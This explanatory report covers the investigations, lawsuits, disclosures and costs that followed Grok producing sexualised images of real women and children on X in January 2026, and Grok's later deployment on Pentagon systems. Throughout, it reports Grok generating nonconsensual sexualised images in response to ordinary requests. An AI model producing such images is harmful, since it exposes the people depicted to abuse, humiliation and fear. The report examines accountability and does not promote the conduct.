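Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. The ICO is examining how xAI developed and released Grok, whether the companies used people's data lawfully, and whether they had safeguards against harmful edited images. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the whole EU because the company has its European base in Dublin, began an inquiry later that month. Neither authority is known to have reached a decision.

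Hendrix and Jahangir recorded that Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, disagreed with his government colleagues in January about who was responsible for the images. He said it was the users who made them, not X.

Canada's case may have advanced furthest. Its privacy commissioner was already investigating X and on 15 January expanded the investigation to cover xAI and the deepfakes. Weisberger (2026), in *Elon Musk’s legal problems have gone international, so naturally he’s doing politics*, listed a Canadian finding of a privacy-law violation among Musk's troubles by July. The investigation began before the images spread, so the finding may rest on other conduct. If it covers the deepfakes, it is the only known finding by a regulator against the companies over them.

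### The Paris investigation and Musk's missed summons

French prosecutors, who can pursue both companies and the people who run them, said on 2 January that they would look into the deepfakes. On 3 February French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office. The case also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and claims that X had boosted far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which drew on Deutsche Welle.

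Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. By 7 May they had handed the case to investigating judges. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that prosecutors had asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X and xAI under formal investigation. Under French law, this would make them official suspects but would not necessarily lead to a trial. If a suspect ignores a summons from the judges, they can issue a warrant with the same legal effect. Musk's absence therefore cannot stop the case, though it makes questioning or punishing him much harder.

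Prosecutors also suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. The timing of the Series E and the merger weakens that suspicion, because both used a price set before the images spread. SpaceX's stock market listing would be a more plausible motive, but prosecutors would still need evidence of Musk's intent.

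In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a book due out on 2 September (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). The judges are not known to have agreed since.

### The US federal government

No US federal body is known to have taken enforcement action against xAI or X over the images. Of the two sets of federal laws relevant in January, the one against child sexual abuse material applies to anyone who produces or possesses it. The Justice Department told reporters it would "aggressively prosecute" such people, apparently without mentioning Grok or xAI.

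The other was the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025. It criminalized knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored it, called the Grok pictures "a clear violation". That is doubtful for many of the pictures, because the Act covers nudity and sexual acts, and most of those that researchers documented on X showed people in bikinis or underwear. Similarly, the pictures that Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed by mid-January as possible child exploitation had not met the threshold under Australian law.

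The Act's duties for platforms did not begin until 19 May 2026. Since then, platforms have had to offer a way to report such images and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these duties, sent warning letters to a dozen websites that week.

Maddie, the student whose reports to X went unanswered, had no such deadline. She might not have one today either, since a bikini picture usually isn't an intimate image under the Act. The duty also begins only after publication, so it doesn't require xAI to stop Grok from making the picture.

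Seeking less supervision, X petitioned the FTC on 15 May to cancel or change a 2022 order that requires the company to report regularly on its handling of users' data, as Budington (2026) explained in *EFF and Allies*. The order is about privacy and long predates the images, but it gives the FTC authority over X that it would not have over a new company.

Where the federal government intervened, it sided with the companies. In January a State Department official warned Britain against banning X. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from Washington on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the DSA. In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's attempt to stop a Minnesota law against nudification (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A British minister or European commissioner who wanted to block X now had to consider how the United States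 would react, though none of this proves that a foreign regulator held back. Ofcom had a formal case open throughout, and its slowness has ordinary explanations.

### The states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent it a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The letter threatened legal action but was not a court order. A group of 35 state attorneys general also wrote to xAI that month about the images. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suits those two states filed on 23 November as the first by any US state over the issue, so California had still not sued ten months after its letter.

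Minnesota passed a law prohibiting technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to a picture that did not show one, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. If a court counted each image as a violation, the penalties for about 640 images would equal Ofcom's maximum fine. The law took effect on 1 August, so it does not cover the images Grok generated in January, and its wording would probably exclude most bikini pictures.

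xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting speech according to its content and by covering too much. It asked for an emergency order two days later, three days before the law was to take effect. The judge refused. On 4 September he also declined to suspend the law while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

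Minnesota can enforce its "nudification" ban for now. In *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, Klasfeld (2026) quotes the judge, Donovan Frank, as saying that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing these images. But Frank based his ruling largely on xAI's delay, so the free-speech argument could still succeed.

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI, which SpaceX had by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, under consumer protection law. The states say the companies promised users safety but left out safeguards that competitors used. As an example of those promises, they cite X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. Virginia's complaint calls the companies' weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature," as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

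This approach makes Section 230 less of an obstacle. That federal law, from 1996, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, but a claim that a company misled customers about its own product concerns what the company said. The states still have to show that the promises were false or misleading, and a policy that forbids abuse is not obviously a promise that the software will prevent it.

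Oregon also cites reports to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for suspected child exploitation online. xAI and X together sent it 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January, an increase of 88%, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count also rises when a company detects more abuse, and it includes everything on X. More damaging is the complaint's figure that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI made from 2025 onwards were initially usable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

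The company replied that the people who made such material had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It said it had "acted promptly" to tighten those safeguards and now screens every prompt and finished image. Evidence from January casts doubt on this account, since plain requests had worked and Reuters' reporters were still getting sexualised images at the end of the month. However, the company promised to block only "explicit" images, which those reporters had not requested.

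Oregon wants civil penalties for each violation, a permanent injunction and the surrender of any profits from the conduct. It says its claim exceeds $1 million but has not named a total. An injunction could matter more than the money if it set specific safeguards that a court could enforce.

### Private lawsuits

A group of women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations filed a proposed class action against xAI in federal court in California. The suit will cover everyone in the same position only if a judge approves it as a class action. The rulings so far have been procedural, and the women have won the known ones. In July a judge let them keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September xAI failed to get the case paused or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker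 Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

The ruling that the women could sue without giving their names may have kept some of them from dropping out. Someone suing over a fake sexual picture of herself risks drawing more attention to it, and xAI's owner has one of the largest audiences in the world.

Other plaintiffs were children, or say that Grok users made images from childhood pictures of them. Three Tennessee teenagers are suing over sexual images, some of which abusers made from one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Another proposed class action, filed in August, accuses xAI of training Grok on its own abusive output, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. This unproven allegation is much more serious than one of weak filtering,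 because it would mean that xAI used illegal material to build its product.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a company from claims about pictures its own AI made. These cases may settle that question, which the regulators' cases largely avoid. An ordinary platform can say that a user created the post. Here a user wrote the request, but Grok produced the picture and published it from its own account.

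xAI has also gone to court against a user. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) noted the irony in July. The suit fits X's early position that users were to blame. Both the user and the company can be responsible for the same image, so winning that case would not clear xAI in the others.

### The faster levers

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, both without waiting for a full investigation. Malaysia said it would restore access only when effective safeguards were in place, particularly for women and children, and on 13 January it announced legal action against X and xAI. The blocks took effect at once but applied only within those countries, so they could not stop someone elsewhere from using Grok to digitally undress a Malaysian woman in a photograph. They also cut off people in both countries who used Grok for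 harmless purposes.

Apple reportedly threatened to remove the Grok app from its App Store. Apple can do this under its own rules without proving a legal violation, and removal would have affected the standalone app, which Ofcom could not act against. On 9 January three Democratic senators publicly urged Apple and Google to enforce their terms against X and Grok. Because Apple made its threat in private, it is hard to tell which changes the threat influenced. It did not lead to a quick cleanup of the standalone service, which could still produce full nudity after 14 January.

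xAI's first change was to limit free image generation on X, on 9 January. By then Paris prosecutors had announced their inquiry, India had sent X a formal notice and the Commission had ordered it to keep documents. Ofcom's deadline for an explanation fell on the same day, so British pressure is a plausible trigger. The bans in Indonesia and Malaysia came later and cannot have prompted the limit, although the Associated Press story that OPB carried in November presents it as a response to them and to investigations elsewhere.

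They could have contributed to the second change, the filter on pictures of real people in revealing clothes. AI Forensics found that the share of such images had fallen sharply by 13 and 14 January, after the two blocks and the start of Ofcom's formal investigation. Malaysia had asked for almost exactly this kind of safeguard. California's investigation came too late to explain a filter that was probably already running, though it may have affected when X announced it. Bad publicity was also growing throughout, so the change can't be credited to any of these actions alone.

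The table counts days from 31 December, when the requests surged.

| Route | Whom or what it reaches | First formal step | First effect on Grok or X | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | X, xAI and their managers | Day 2 | None known | Judges are investigating |
| Ofcom | X; xAI only on age checks | Day 5 | Day 9, if its deadline prompted the paywall | Open, with no provisional findings known |
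| European Commission | X | Day 8 | None known | Undecided |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Local access to Grok | Days 10 and 11 | Immediate locally; perhaps days 13–14 elsewhere | The blocks were temporary |
| California | xAI | Day 14 | None known | No lawsuit by 23 November |
| Britain's ICO | X and xAI | Day 34 | None known | No decision known |
| Irish data protection authority | X | February | None known | No decision known |
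| Minnesota's law | xAI and other toolmakers | Day 213, when it took effect | None known | In force while xAI appeals |
| Oregon and Virginia | SpaceX, X and xAI | Day 327 | None known | Newly filed |

The only change that Ofcom certainly caused is the repair to X's age checks. Ofcom announced the repair on day 287, and it had little to do with Grok.

Griffiths has suggested that Parliament could help Ofcom act faster by letting it order temporary measures in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards, while an investigation continues. In January, such a power might have let Ofcom require X to switch off Grok's editing of real people's photographs within days. Britain would not have had to block a whole social network, and Ofcom could have taken longer to decide on the fine. The power would not have covered Grok's own app unless Parliament had also extended the Act to images that chatbots make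 in private.

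## What the legal risk cost xAI's owners

xAI could leave the images out when it announced its $20 billion round in January. Five months later SpaceX, its new owner, sold shares to the public and had to tell buyers about them.

### Why a public sale forces disclosure

A company that offers shares to the American public must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, and publish a prospectus with audited accounts, its main risks and its significant legal cases. Private rounds such as the Series E are usually exempt, on the theory that wealthy and professional investors can demand the facts themselves. Those investors may learn things about the company that are never made public.

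Fraud is illegal in both private and public sales of securities. In a public sale, buyers can also sue over a materially false or incomplete prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so the company's lawyers have good reason to disclose bad news. The SEC does not guarantee that the prospectus is accurate.

SpaceX sent its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2* (2026) to the SEC on 7 May. Its *Form S-1* (2026) made the company's risks public on 20 May, and an amended version followed on 3 June.

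### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

In the June version, SpaceX wrote that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode "present heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It said these features could lead to lawsuits, lost advertisers and limits on where it could sell Grok. It also warned that Apple or Google could remove its apps for breaking their content rules, which Apple had reportedly already threatened to do.

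This attributes the danger to optional modes for people who want cruder output, but the January pictures on X came from the ordinary Grok account, where users did not have to switch anything on.

SpaceX disclosed that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating claims that people had used its AI to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised images of children, and that it faced proposed class actions over the same claims. It said such investigations could lead to loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", but did not name the markets. It may have meant Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok in January, or Brazil, which blocked X in 2024 over an unrelated dispute.

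Companies list a wide range of risks in their filings, and much of this is boilerplate. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter includes the standard line that discussing a risk "is not an indication that any such risks have occurred", although several of them had occurred by then.

The admission about lost markets is better than boilerplate, though it probably reflects case law more than candour. American courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing a harm as only possible when it has already happened.

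The warnings are still useful to people who might sue. If "Spicy" mode later produces nonconsensual images of someone, that person's lawyers can point out that SpaceX told investors about the risk and kept the feature. That would make it harder for the company to blame only the users who broke its rules. The warnings help less with the January images, which came before the filing.

The warnings, however, are weak evidence of accountability. They describe danger to SpaceX's business, and SpaceX owes the disclosure to people who buy its shares. SpaceX did not use them to promise changes to either mode. By contrast, the risk reports that X produced under EU law did not mention Grok. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the scandal had made the risk impossible to ignore by May. But thousands of shareholders can sue a company that leaves a risk out of a prospectus, while X had so far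 not been penalized for leaving Grok out of its European reports.

### How much of the $530 million is for Grok

At the end of 2025, SpaceX and its subsidiaries had accrued $530 million for probable litigation losses that they could reasonably estimate. SpaceX did not break the sum down by case, and its notes do not show that any of it was for Grok.

*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a WIRED story, suggested that some of the accrual could be for Grok lawsuits. That is possible, but the dates make a large share unlikely. The first Grok lawsuit that SpaceX lists is a proposed class action filed in California on 23 January 2026, more than three weeks after the accrual date. A second followed on 16 March. On 24 March the city of Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX under its consumer protection rules.

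SpaceX's auditor signed off the 2025 accounts on 30 March, by which time the company knew about all three suits. It could have included them in the December figure, but only for harm done by 31 December, the day the surge began. It would also have had to decide that it would probably lose, while it was promising to defend itself "vigorously".

Older disputes could account for much of the $530 million. In 2025 a jury awarded $105 million against Twitter for infringing a patent with its former video apps Vine and Periscope, and the judge added $67 million in interest. The European Commission's €120 million fine of December 2025 comes to about $140 million. If SpaceX accrued both in full, they make up nearly three-fifths of the total. It is appealing against both, so it may have accrued less. It also faces music publishers and two Dutch privacy groups in court.

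The accrual then shrank from $399 million at the end of March, even as the number of Grok cases grew. SpaceX disclosed an accrual of $354 million in its first quarterly report as a public company, published on 4 August, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). A company's accrual falls when it pays or settles a claim or lowers an estimate. SpaceX may have added something for Grok in those months, but if so, it subtracted more for other cases.

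*SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes the August figure as covering a range of litigation, including privacy, content moderation and patents. *Musk provisiona 354 millones en SpaceX por litigios con X y Grok* (Economía Digital, 2026) links the figure to X and Grok in its headline, so readers could easily mistake it for the cost of the deepfakes.

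Grok's share of the accrual is unknown, so the table assigns the whole accrual to Grok to give an upper limit. The last column uses the $92 million a day that xAI and X were spending in early 2026.

| Date | Accrual | Share of the $20 billion round | Share of the $250 billion merger value | Days of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $530 million | 2.65% | 0.21% | 5.8 |
| 31 March 2026 | $399 million | 2.0% | 0.16% | 4.3 |
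| 30 June 2026 | $354 million | 1.8% | 0.14% | 3.8 |

Even on an impossibly pessimistic reading of the accrual, $530 million is a minor expense compared with the $20 billion xAI was raising. It is about a sixth of the $3.2 billion that X and xAI took in during 2025, so it would have been a significant expense for a business that relied on its own revenue. But xAI relied on its investors' money, and a legal bill of that size was no threat as long as they kept funding the company.

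### Costs that are not in the accrual

The accrual does not include losses from other matters, however large they might turn out to be, because SpaceX said it could not estimate them. Even when a company can estimate a range of losses, American accounting rules require it to record the lowest figure if no other is more likely.

The figures also exclude future fines unless SpaceX considers them probable. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fines would be about $320 million from Ofcom and $190 million from the European Commission, which together nearly equal the December accrual. Regulators rarely impose the maximum. Oregon and Virginia sued in November, too late to affect any of the figures in the table.

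Losses from the class actions are the hardest to estimate. The plaintiffs want punitive damages and the surrender of profits as well as compensation, and the March suit also relies on federal statutes that SpaceX does not name. One federal law entitles victims of certain child sexual exploitation crimes to $150,000 each without proof of their losses. If it applied to xAI, about 3,500 successful claims would use up the $530 million accrual, and more claims could push losses far beyond it. That prospect is remote, because pictures of children in swimwear or underwear might not qualify and no court has yet held xAI responsible for any of the images.

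An accrual doesn't include revenue lost when customers leave, and the cause of that loss is hard to determine. Advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026. If the images had caused the whole fall and it had continued at that rate for a year, the loss would have been $400 million, more than the August accrual.

This pressure has since weakened, because the AI business now depends less on the public. Its revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter (Engadget, *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, 2026) to $7.6 billion in the third. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth partly to renting out computing power and to buying Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Anthropic, a rival AI laboratory, agreed in May to pay SpaceX a monthly fee for computing capacity until 2029.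 A company renting computing power has much less reason to leave over Grok's pictures than an advertiser whose brand appears beside them.

The women and children in the pictures suffer harms that don't appear in any company's accounts, such as the time Maddie and her friends spent reporting images and the fear of retaliation among the women who sued. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the transaction. Lawsuits and fines are the main ways to make xAI pay for it, and so far they have made the company pay for little or none of it.

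If SpaceX paid the entire $530 million accrual to the people in the pictures, they would receive about $290 per image, based on the New York Times estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

### The first price that outsiders set

SpaceX, xAI's new parent, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 12 June. It sold about 556 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, nearly four times as much as the Series E. The buyers were the first outsiders to put a price on the company since the scandal, and they could read the warnings about Grok before they bought.

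At SpaceX's listing price, xAI's Series E investors had gained 28% in about six months. They had paid $75.46 for each xAI share, which after the merger and a five-for-one split in May had become about 0.72 of a SpaceX share, worth $97. Many of the investors could not sell immediately, because a lock-up barred employees and other insiders from selling until 6 August, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

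By then the shares had slipped. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported that they closed at $125.33 on 4 August and fell more than 8% in after-hours trading once the quarterly results were out. The results included the $354 million accrual, but that can't explain a drop that took more than $100 billion off SpaceX's value, especially as the accrual had shrunk since March. Series E investors would lose money only if they sold below about $105.

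The scandal may still have cost the owners something. Buyers in June were paying for rockets and Starlink as well as Grok, and they might have paid more for SpaceX without the lawsuits. But any discount was too small to wipe out the owners' gain.

Some investors objected to the sale. SOC Investment Group, an activist shareholder group that works with union pension funds, warned potential buyers that SpaceX was overvalued and had problems with transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. The governance complaint is the most relevant to Grok because it concerns whether shareholders could make SpaceX change anything.

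### What shareholders can do about Musk

Shareholders other than Musk can do very little by voting. SpaceX has two main classes of shares, Class A with one vote per share and Class B with ten. After the listing, Musk held about 82.4% of the votes, nearly all through Class B shares, which also elect a majority of the board. Nasdaq treats SpaceX as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules.

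In mid-October there were 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares. Class A made up 61% of the company but had 13% of the votes. The shares sold in June for $75 billion carried less than 1% of the votes. Even if every other shareholder backed a resolution to switch off the "Spicy" mode, Musk could defeat it alone.

Going to court is not much easier. SpaceX's charter protects directors and officers from paying damages to the company or its shareholders as far as Texas law allows, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. The company must also cover their legal costs, judgments and fines if they met a set standard of conduct. Shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, but the money would go to them, not to the people Grok undressed in images. The more fully SpaceX disclosed the Grok cases, the weaker such a suit would be.

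Unhappy shareholders can also sell, which puts pressure on a company that will soon need to raise money again, as xAI did about every six months. SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, so it could ignore such sales for longer.

Musk has more money in SpaceX than anyone else, so he would lose the most if Grok seriously damaged the company. He could also order expensive safeguards without persuading anybody. But this argument for concentrated control holds only if unsafe products threaten the company's value, and on the evidence so far the images hardly did.

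Musk's pay gives him no additional reason to make Grok safer, because none of the conditions SpaceX lists for his two share awards concerns Grok's safety. In November 2025 xAI granted him shares in 12 steps that depended on its valuation. The first step, worth 1% of the company or about $2.1 billion, required a valuation of $213 billion and at least $2 billion raised from investors. He had reached it by March 2026, most likely through the Series E. SpaceX then replaced the award with one that depends on SpaceX's market value and on building data centres in space.

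The US government, as a large customer, may have more influence than the shareholders. Federal agencies provided roughly $3.7 billion of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or about a fifth of the total, counting xAI and X. That is seven times the December accrual, and SpaceX warned investors that the government can cancel its contracts at any time.

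## From contract to daily use: how Grok reached Pentagon staff

The Pentagon's contract for Grok, signed in July 2025, had a ceiling of $200 million and guaranteed xAI only $2 million. It was at most a small part of the $3.7 billion that SpaceX and xAI took in from federal agencies that year. The contract did not give staff immediate access to Grok, which they could first open on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, more than 13 months later.

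Headlines often treated contracts, announcements, security accreditations and actual use as the same thing. A contract commits the Pentagon to pay a company for some work, an announcement describes a plan, and a security accreditation allows a system to hold certain kinds of data. None of these means that anyone is using Grok at work.

| Date | Step | Days before Grok opened on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
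| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces a contract for prototypes | 413 |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon agrees to put Grok on GenAI.mil in "early 2026" | 252 |
| 12 January 2026 | Hegseth promises Grok within the month | 231 |
| 23 February | An official confirms an agreement on classified systems | 189 |
| 1 May | The Pentagon signs classified-network agreements with SpaceX and six other companies | 122 |
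| 15 June | The Pentagon's AI chief swears that US forces used Grok against Iran | 77 |
| 31 August | Grok opens on GenAI.mil | 0 |

### The contract of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". Many reports shortened this to a $200 million contract. Each company's earnings above the $2 million minimum depended on how its work went, according to NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition to the Pentagon’s set*. At the rate xAI and X were spending in early 2026, $2 million would last about half an hour and $200 million about two days. The amount xAI has received is not public.

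The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the news site obtained by suing the government. The money was for prototypes, which all four companies agreed to build for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat. They also agreed to brief officials on their models, forecast the risks of future ones and take part in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings on its missions. Later versions of the contracts added more work, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

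xAI joined the programme late. Glenn Parham, a technical lead for generative AI at the CDAO, worked on the plans for about five months, starting in October 2024. He told NBC News that nobody had held a single discussion with xAI by the time he left in March 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the point in a letter to the Pentagon, according to Sen. Warren's office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, but she was citing press reports, so her letter is not a second source for it.

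Parham had inside knowledge of the programme but left before xAI joined, so he could not say who added it or why. The CDAO did not answer when NBC News asked. Musk had been a White House adviser earlier that year, which raises the suspicion of a favour. A simple favour is less likely, though, because by July he and President Trump were feuding and Trump was threatening his government contracts. Grok also scored well on some difficult tests, so an official who wanted several suppliers would have had a legitimate reason to include it.

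The contract did not authorise anyone to run Grok on a military network. The Pentagon told NBC News that each company would first have to get its models authorised for the networks where they would be used. According to Parham, this had taken Anthropic and OpenAI more than a year each, from filing the paperwork to approval, and xAI had not been through the process by March. He expected xAI to take much longer than the others to reach government users.

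### Two promises

In its December announcement, the War Department set a target of "early 2026" for Grok's first deployment on GenAI.mil. It referred to "newly IL5-certified capabilities", as if xAI already had the accreditation. xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) was slightly more careful, describing what staff could do with the company's models "when made generally available at IL5", which made access depend on a step that had not happened yet. Neither document gave a date for the accreditation.

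Three weeks later, in a speech at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in South Texas, Hegseth shortened this timeline to the end of January. He also promised that the world's leading AI models would "very soon" be on "every unclassified and classified network" in the department, according to the Associated Press story on WYSU. He planned to make data from military IT systems and intelligence databases available to the models.

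Grok was still not on the site at the end of January, but some reporters wrote as if it had been added. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described ChatGPT as joining Grok and Gemini there, and gave the date of the December agreement as the date Grok was added. Later that month, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* listed all three models as available on the military's unclassified systems.

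Later reports contradict this. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) still described Grok as a planned addition to GenAI.mil, as did DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) in June. The Pentagon's own article by Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, dates the launch of both Grok and ChatGPT to 31 August. Axios may have meant another unclassified system, since the CDAO also supplied AI models to military commands through an Army service. On GenAI.mil, though, staff had only Gemini for almost nine months.

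### Grok reached classified systems first

A Defense Department official confirmed to Axios on 23 February that xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model in those systems. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" term that Anthropic was refusing. DW reported that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.

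In a sworn statement of 15 June, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, made the first detailed claim that US forces had used Grok. He wrote that a government version of Grok had enabled them to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). That is about one target every three minutes. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Used In US Military Operations Against Iran* (Rana, 2026) placed this use within Project Maven, the military's programme for combining and analysing data from many sources. Maven has become central to the Pentagon's work, and its software has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

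A senior official has good reason not to lie under oath, but the statement was also meant to help the Trump administration win a legal argument. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses xAI in a lawsuit of illegally polluting the air with its data centre near Memphis. The administration was asking the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the military needed the site, so it helped to make Grok sound important.

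"Enabled" is also vague. It could mean that Grok proposed targets or that it shortened the reports of officers who did. The headline on Fields's story, which described Grok as being used "to launch thousands of missiles", goes further than the functions Stanley listed, which included support for planning, writing up reports, predicting supply needs and testing assumptions about where enemy forces were.

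Three days earlier, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had described a more limited role for AI. He said specialists still drew up the target lists "independent of AI", and the software helped work out when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. He may have understated AI's role. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Claude in the Iran campaign, including to identify targets. If so, Grok was not the only model involved, and Stanley's figures do not show how much of the work Grok did.

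The timing is also tight, because Central Command was bombing Iran by March. If Stanley meant the early strikes, Grok went from a signed agreement to heavy wartime use within weeks. Officials had told Axios in February that replacing Claude would be very difficult. Grok may already have been in trials, since xAI had written in December of an "ongoing" partnership to supply models for classified work.

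In the most recent known account, on 10 September, Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster than both of them" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Together with Stanley's statement, this makes it very likely that military staff have used Grok in classified work. But both men were defending the Pentagon's choice of suppliers, and a faster model isn't necessarily more accurate. No public figures are known for how many people at the Pentagon use Grok, how often they use it, or how often it is wrong.

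The contract terms are no clearer. OpenAI's amended agreement for classified use has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out in full. The Intercept found no such section in xAI's documents, but the government had not yet released xAI's classified contract, which may contain one.

### What IL5 does and does not check

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into four levels: IL2, IL4, IL5 and IL6. IL2 is for public information, and IL6 is for information classified up to Secret. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* describes IL5 as the highest authorisation for unclassified data.

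If a contracting officer uploads a company's confidential bid and asks Grok to summarise it, IL5 concerns where the bid is stored, how the system separates it from commercial customers' data, and who can access it. Commercial chatbots often keep what users type and train on it, which worried Pentagon security officials early on, according to Breaking Defense. OpenAI promised in February not to use data from GenAI.mil to train its public models. The Pentagon's launch announcement for Grok contains no such promise, although the accreditation may require something similar.

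eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* notes that the IL5 approval covers the environment and the information in it, and leaves open which model is more accurate or better suited to a task. IL5 does not test whether the summary is right or which requests the model will carry out. Grok made the January images in response to ordinary requests, and it could have done the same on a perfectly secure server.

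Other checks may cover a model's behaviour, but the Pentagon has said little about them. In 2025 the CDAO would not fully explain to DefenseScoop whether or how it had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the contracts. In June 2026 Michael said that GenAI.mil had "guardrails" and compared its rules to those for a web browser, which staff can also misuse. The comparison fits an employee who looks up something forbidden better than one who asks a sensible question and gets a false answer, because a browser does not write the answer itself. By that month about 50,000 people, or one in 30 of the site's users, had signed up for training.

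### Why it took 252 days

Grok became available on GenAI.mil 252 days after the December agreement and 231 days after Hegseth's speech. That was 212 days past his end-of-January deadline and five months past the "early 2026" target, if that meant the first quarter. The Pentagon is not known to have explained the delay, and xAI and SpaceX did not respond when DefenseScoop asked for comment at the launch.

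Accreditation is the most natural explanation. If xAI had filed its paperwork on the day the Pentagon announced its contract and taken as long as Anthropic and OpenAI, it would have received approval some time after mid-July 2026. Grok launched at the end of August. Parham's forecast therefore looks accurate, and Hegseth seems to have made his promise without much regard for the process.

However, ChatGPT was also late. The Pentagon announced it for GenAI.mil in February, but it opened more than six months later, on the same day as Grok. By Parham's account, OpenAI had already been through a long government review by early 2025, and the company said in February that its system ran in authorised government cloud infrastructure. Missing paperwork at xAI cannot explain ChatGPT's delay. Adding any second supplier to the site may have been slow, or the Pentagon may have chosen to release the two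 products together, in which case Grok could have been ready earlier.

SpaceX's takeover of xAI may also have caused some delay, since the product launched under a different supplier name than the December agreement used. No official is known to have blamed the merger.

The evidence suggests that the delay was not a response to the images. Hegseth confirmed the plan in the middle of the scandal, and six weeks later an official confirmed the agreement to put Grok on classified systems, where a mistake could do more damage. If the department had been holding Grok back over its behaviour, it probably would not have started with those systems.

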